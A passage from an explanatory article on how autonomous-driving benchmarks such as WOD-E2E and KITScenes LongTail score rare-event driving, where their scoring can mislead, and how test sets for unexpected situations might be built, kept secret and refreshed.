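WOD-E2E contains 4,021 recordings of 20 seconds each, which Xu and colleagues sorted into 11 categories such as construction, cut-ins and debris. In each recording, a person picks a moment when the unusual event is visible. A prediction model proposes up to 64 paths, and human raters choose three, at least one of which must show good driving. Each path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency.

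A model's path is then compared with each rated path and earns

s × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

where s is the rating and d is the distance from the rated path divided by the permitted distance. At normal speeds, the permitted distance after three seconds is 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise. If a path is rated 8, a model 0.8 metres to its side scores 8, and a model 1.2 metres to its side scores 8 × 0.1^0.2, or about 5. The final score uses the best match among the three paths, averages the results at three and five seconds, and raises anything below 4 to 4.

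This method gives credit for more than one good answer, but because the minimum score is 4, a path that runs into the firefighter can score the same as a safe path that no rater considered. The frame that raters pick may also reveal part of the answer, because the car has already begun to react by then and the model receives the car's recent motion. If the car has started to brake, a model could learn to keep braking without recognising the hazard.

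In KITScenes LongTail, a set of 1,000 nine-second driving recordings from Germany, Wagner and colleagues compare each plan with three reference paths. A plan that matches the expert's path scores 10. The right manoeuvre at the wrong speed scores 7, and a reasonable path that ignores the navigation instruction scores 4. Leaving the road scores 1 and a crash scores 0. Jerky or winding driving lowers the first three scores by up to 2 points, and a partial match earns less. For example, a plan that is 75% similar to a wrong-speed path scores 0.75 × 7 = 5.25.

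A plan that matches no reference path usually scores 3.5 before any comfort penalty, so a crash that no annotator drew could score higher than one that an annotator did draw. In a check on simulated scenes, these scores had a correlation of 0.59 with a closed-loop driving score, compared with −0.45 for distance error (lower error is better). The scores therefore account for about 35% of the variation in closed-loop results, and distance error for about 20%. The check used paths from only one driving model, so it does not show how well the scores rank different models.

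Whether an event is rare also depends on what it is compared with. Wagner and colleagues include night driving partly because about 88% of nuScenes was recorded in the daytime. A night scene may therefore be outside a model's training distribution even though the people who built the model would expect such scenes.

### Writing a test for the unexpected

Hand-written test scenes cover only the events that their writers thought of. Searching a fleet's recordings can turn up others, but the rule for selecting clips still reflects what the people who chose it expected. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *nuReasoning*, had a vision-language model score driving clips for difficulty, and people confirmed about 82% of those that scored 5 or more out of 10. The researchers kept a clip only if the unusual event made the car change its behaviour. This removes harmless oddities, such as a person in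 a dinosaur costume on the far pavement. It could also remove the most useful failures, because a car that drives into a closed lane without slowing has not changed its behaviour.

Lyu and colleagues select scenes by prediction error, so they don't need a list of categories. Their method can find a combination of movements that nobody had named, but only if the movements appear in the recordings.

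Once a test is published, engineers can collect similar scenes or train directly for the score. Poutine's developers used Waymo's rating formula as the reward for reinforcement learning, and Xu and colleagues attribute much of the resulting gain to that choice. *Driving on Registers* reports a score of 94.6 out of 100 on the first version of NAVSIM, which leaves little room to measure further progress. Such gains can reflect better driving, but as models adapt to a test, their scores become weaker evidence of how they would handle unfamiliar situations.

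Developers can test generalisation by holding out a whole category of scenes from training, such as those with a person directing traffic, and testing on that category. This measures generalisation more directly than a random split, although a pretrained model's web data may still include traffic officers. A company would also return these scenes to the training data before release, so the result is better evidence about the training method than about the released car.

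Secret test sets make it harder to train on the answers. Waymo withholds the ratings and the later driving for its 1,505 test recordings, and some of its cities appear only in the test. Huang and colleagues keep 1,000 clips private. Repeated use still leaks information. If 100 equally good models each had a true success rate of 90% on a secret test of 1,000 scenes, the best would score about 92.4% on average by chance alone, and its developers might mistake luck for progress. Waymo has also published its scene categories, so secrecy protects individual scenes more than the kinds of scene.

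On a closed course, testers can stage a surprise for a real car with real sensors. They could lay a hose across the road, or have a van block the car's view of an officer who has just told it to stop, which would test for the fault behind Waymo's hand-signal recall. Testers can use dummies and soft obstacles so that nobody is in danger. The main weakness is the small number of runs. By the rule of three, after 30 successes in a row testers can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 10%. Repeating one scene 30 times also gives less information about other scenes than staging 30 different ones.

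Outside parties can contribute test scenes that the developers did not think of. Firefighters and police officers are good candidates because they have watched driverless cars fail in scenes that the companies considered unusual. They would need access to each new software release. The developer needs the details of a failure to repair it, but once it has them, the scene cannot be reused as a secret test. A tester with 200 secret scenes could use 40 on each release and then hand them over, but would run out after five releases. Waymo and its competitors update their software several times a year, so testers would have to keep writing new scenes.
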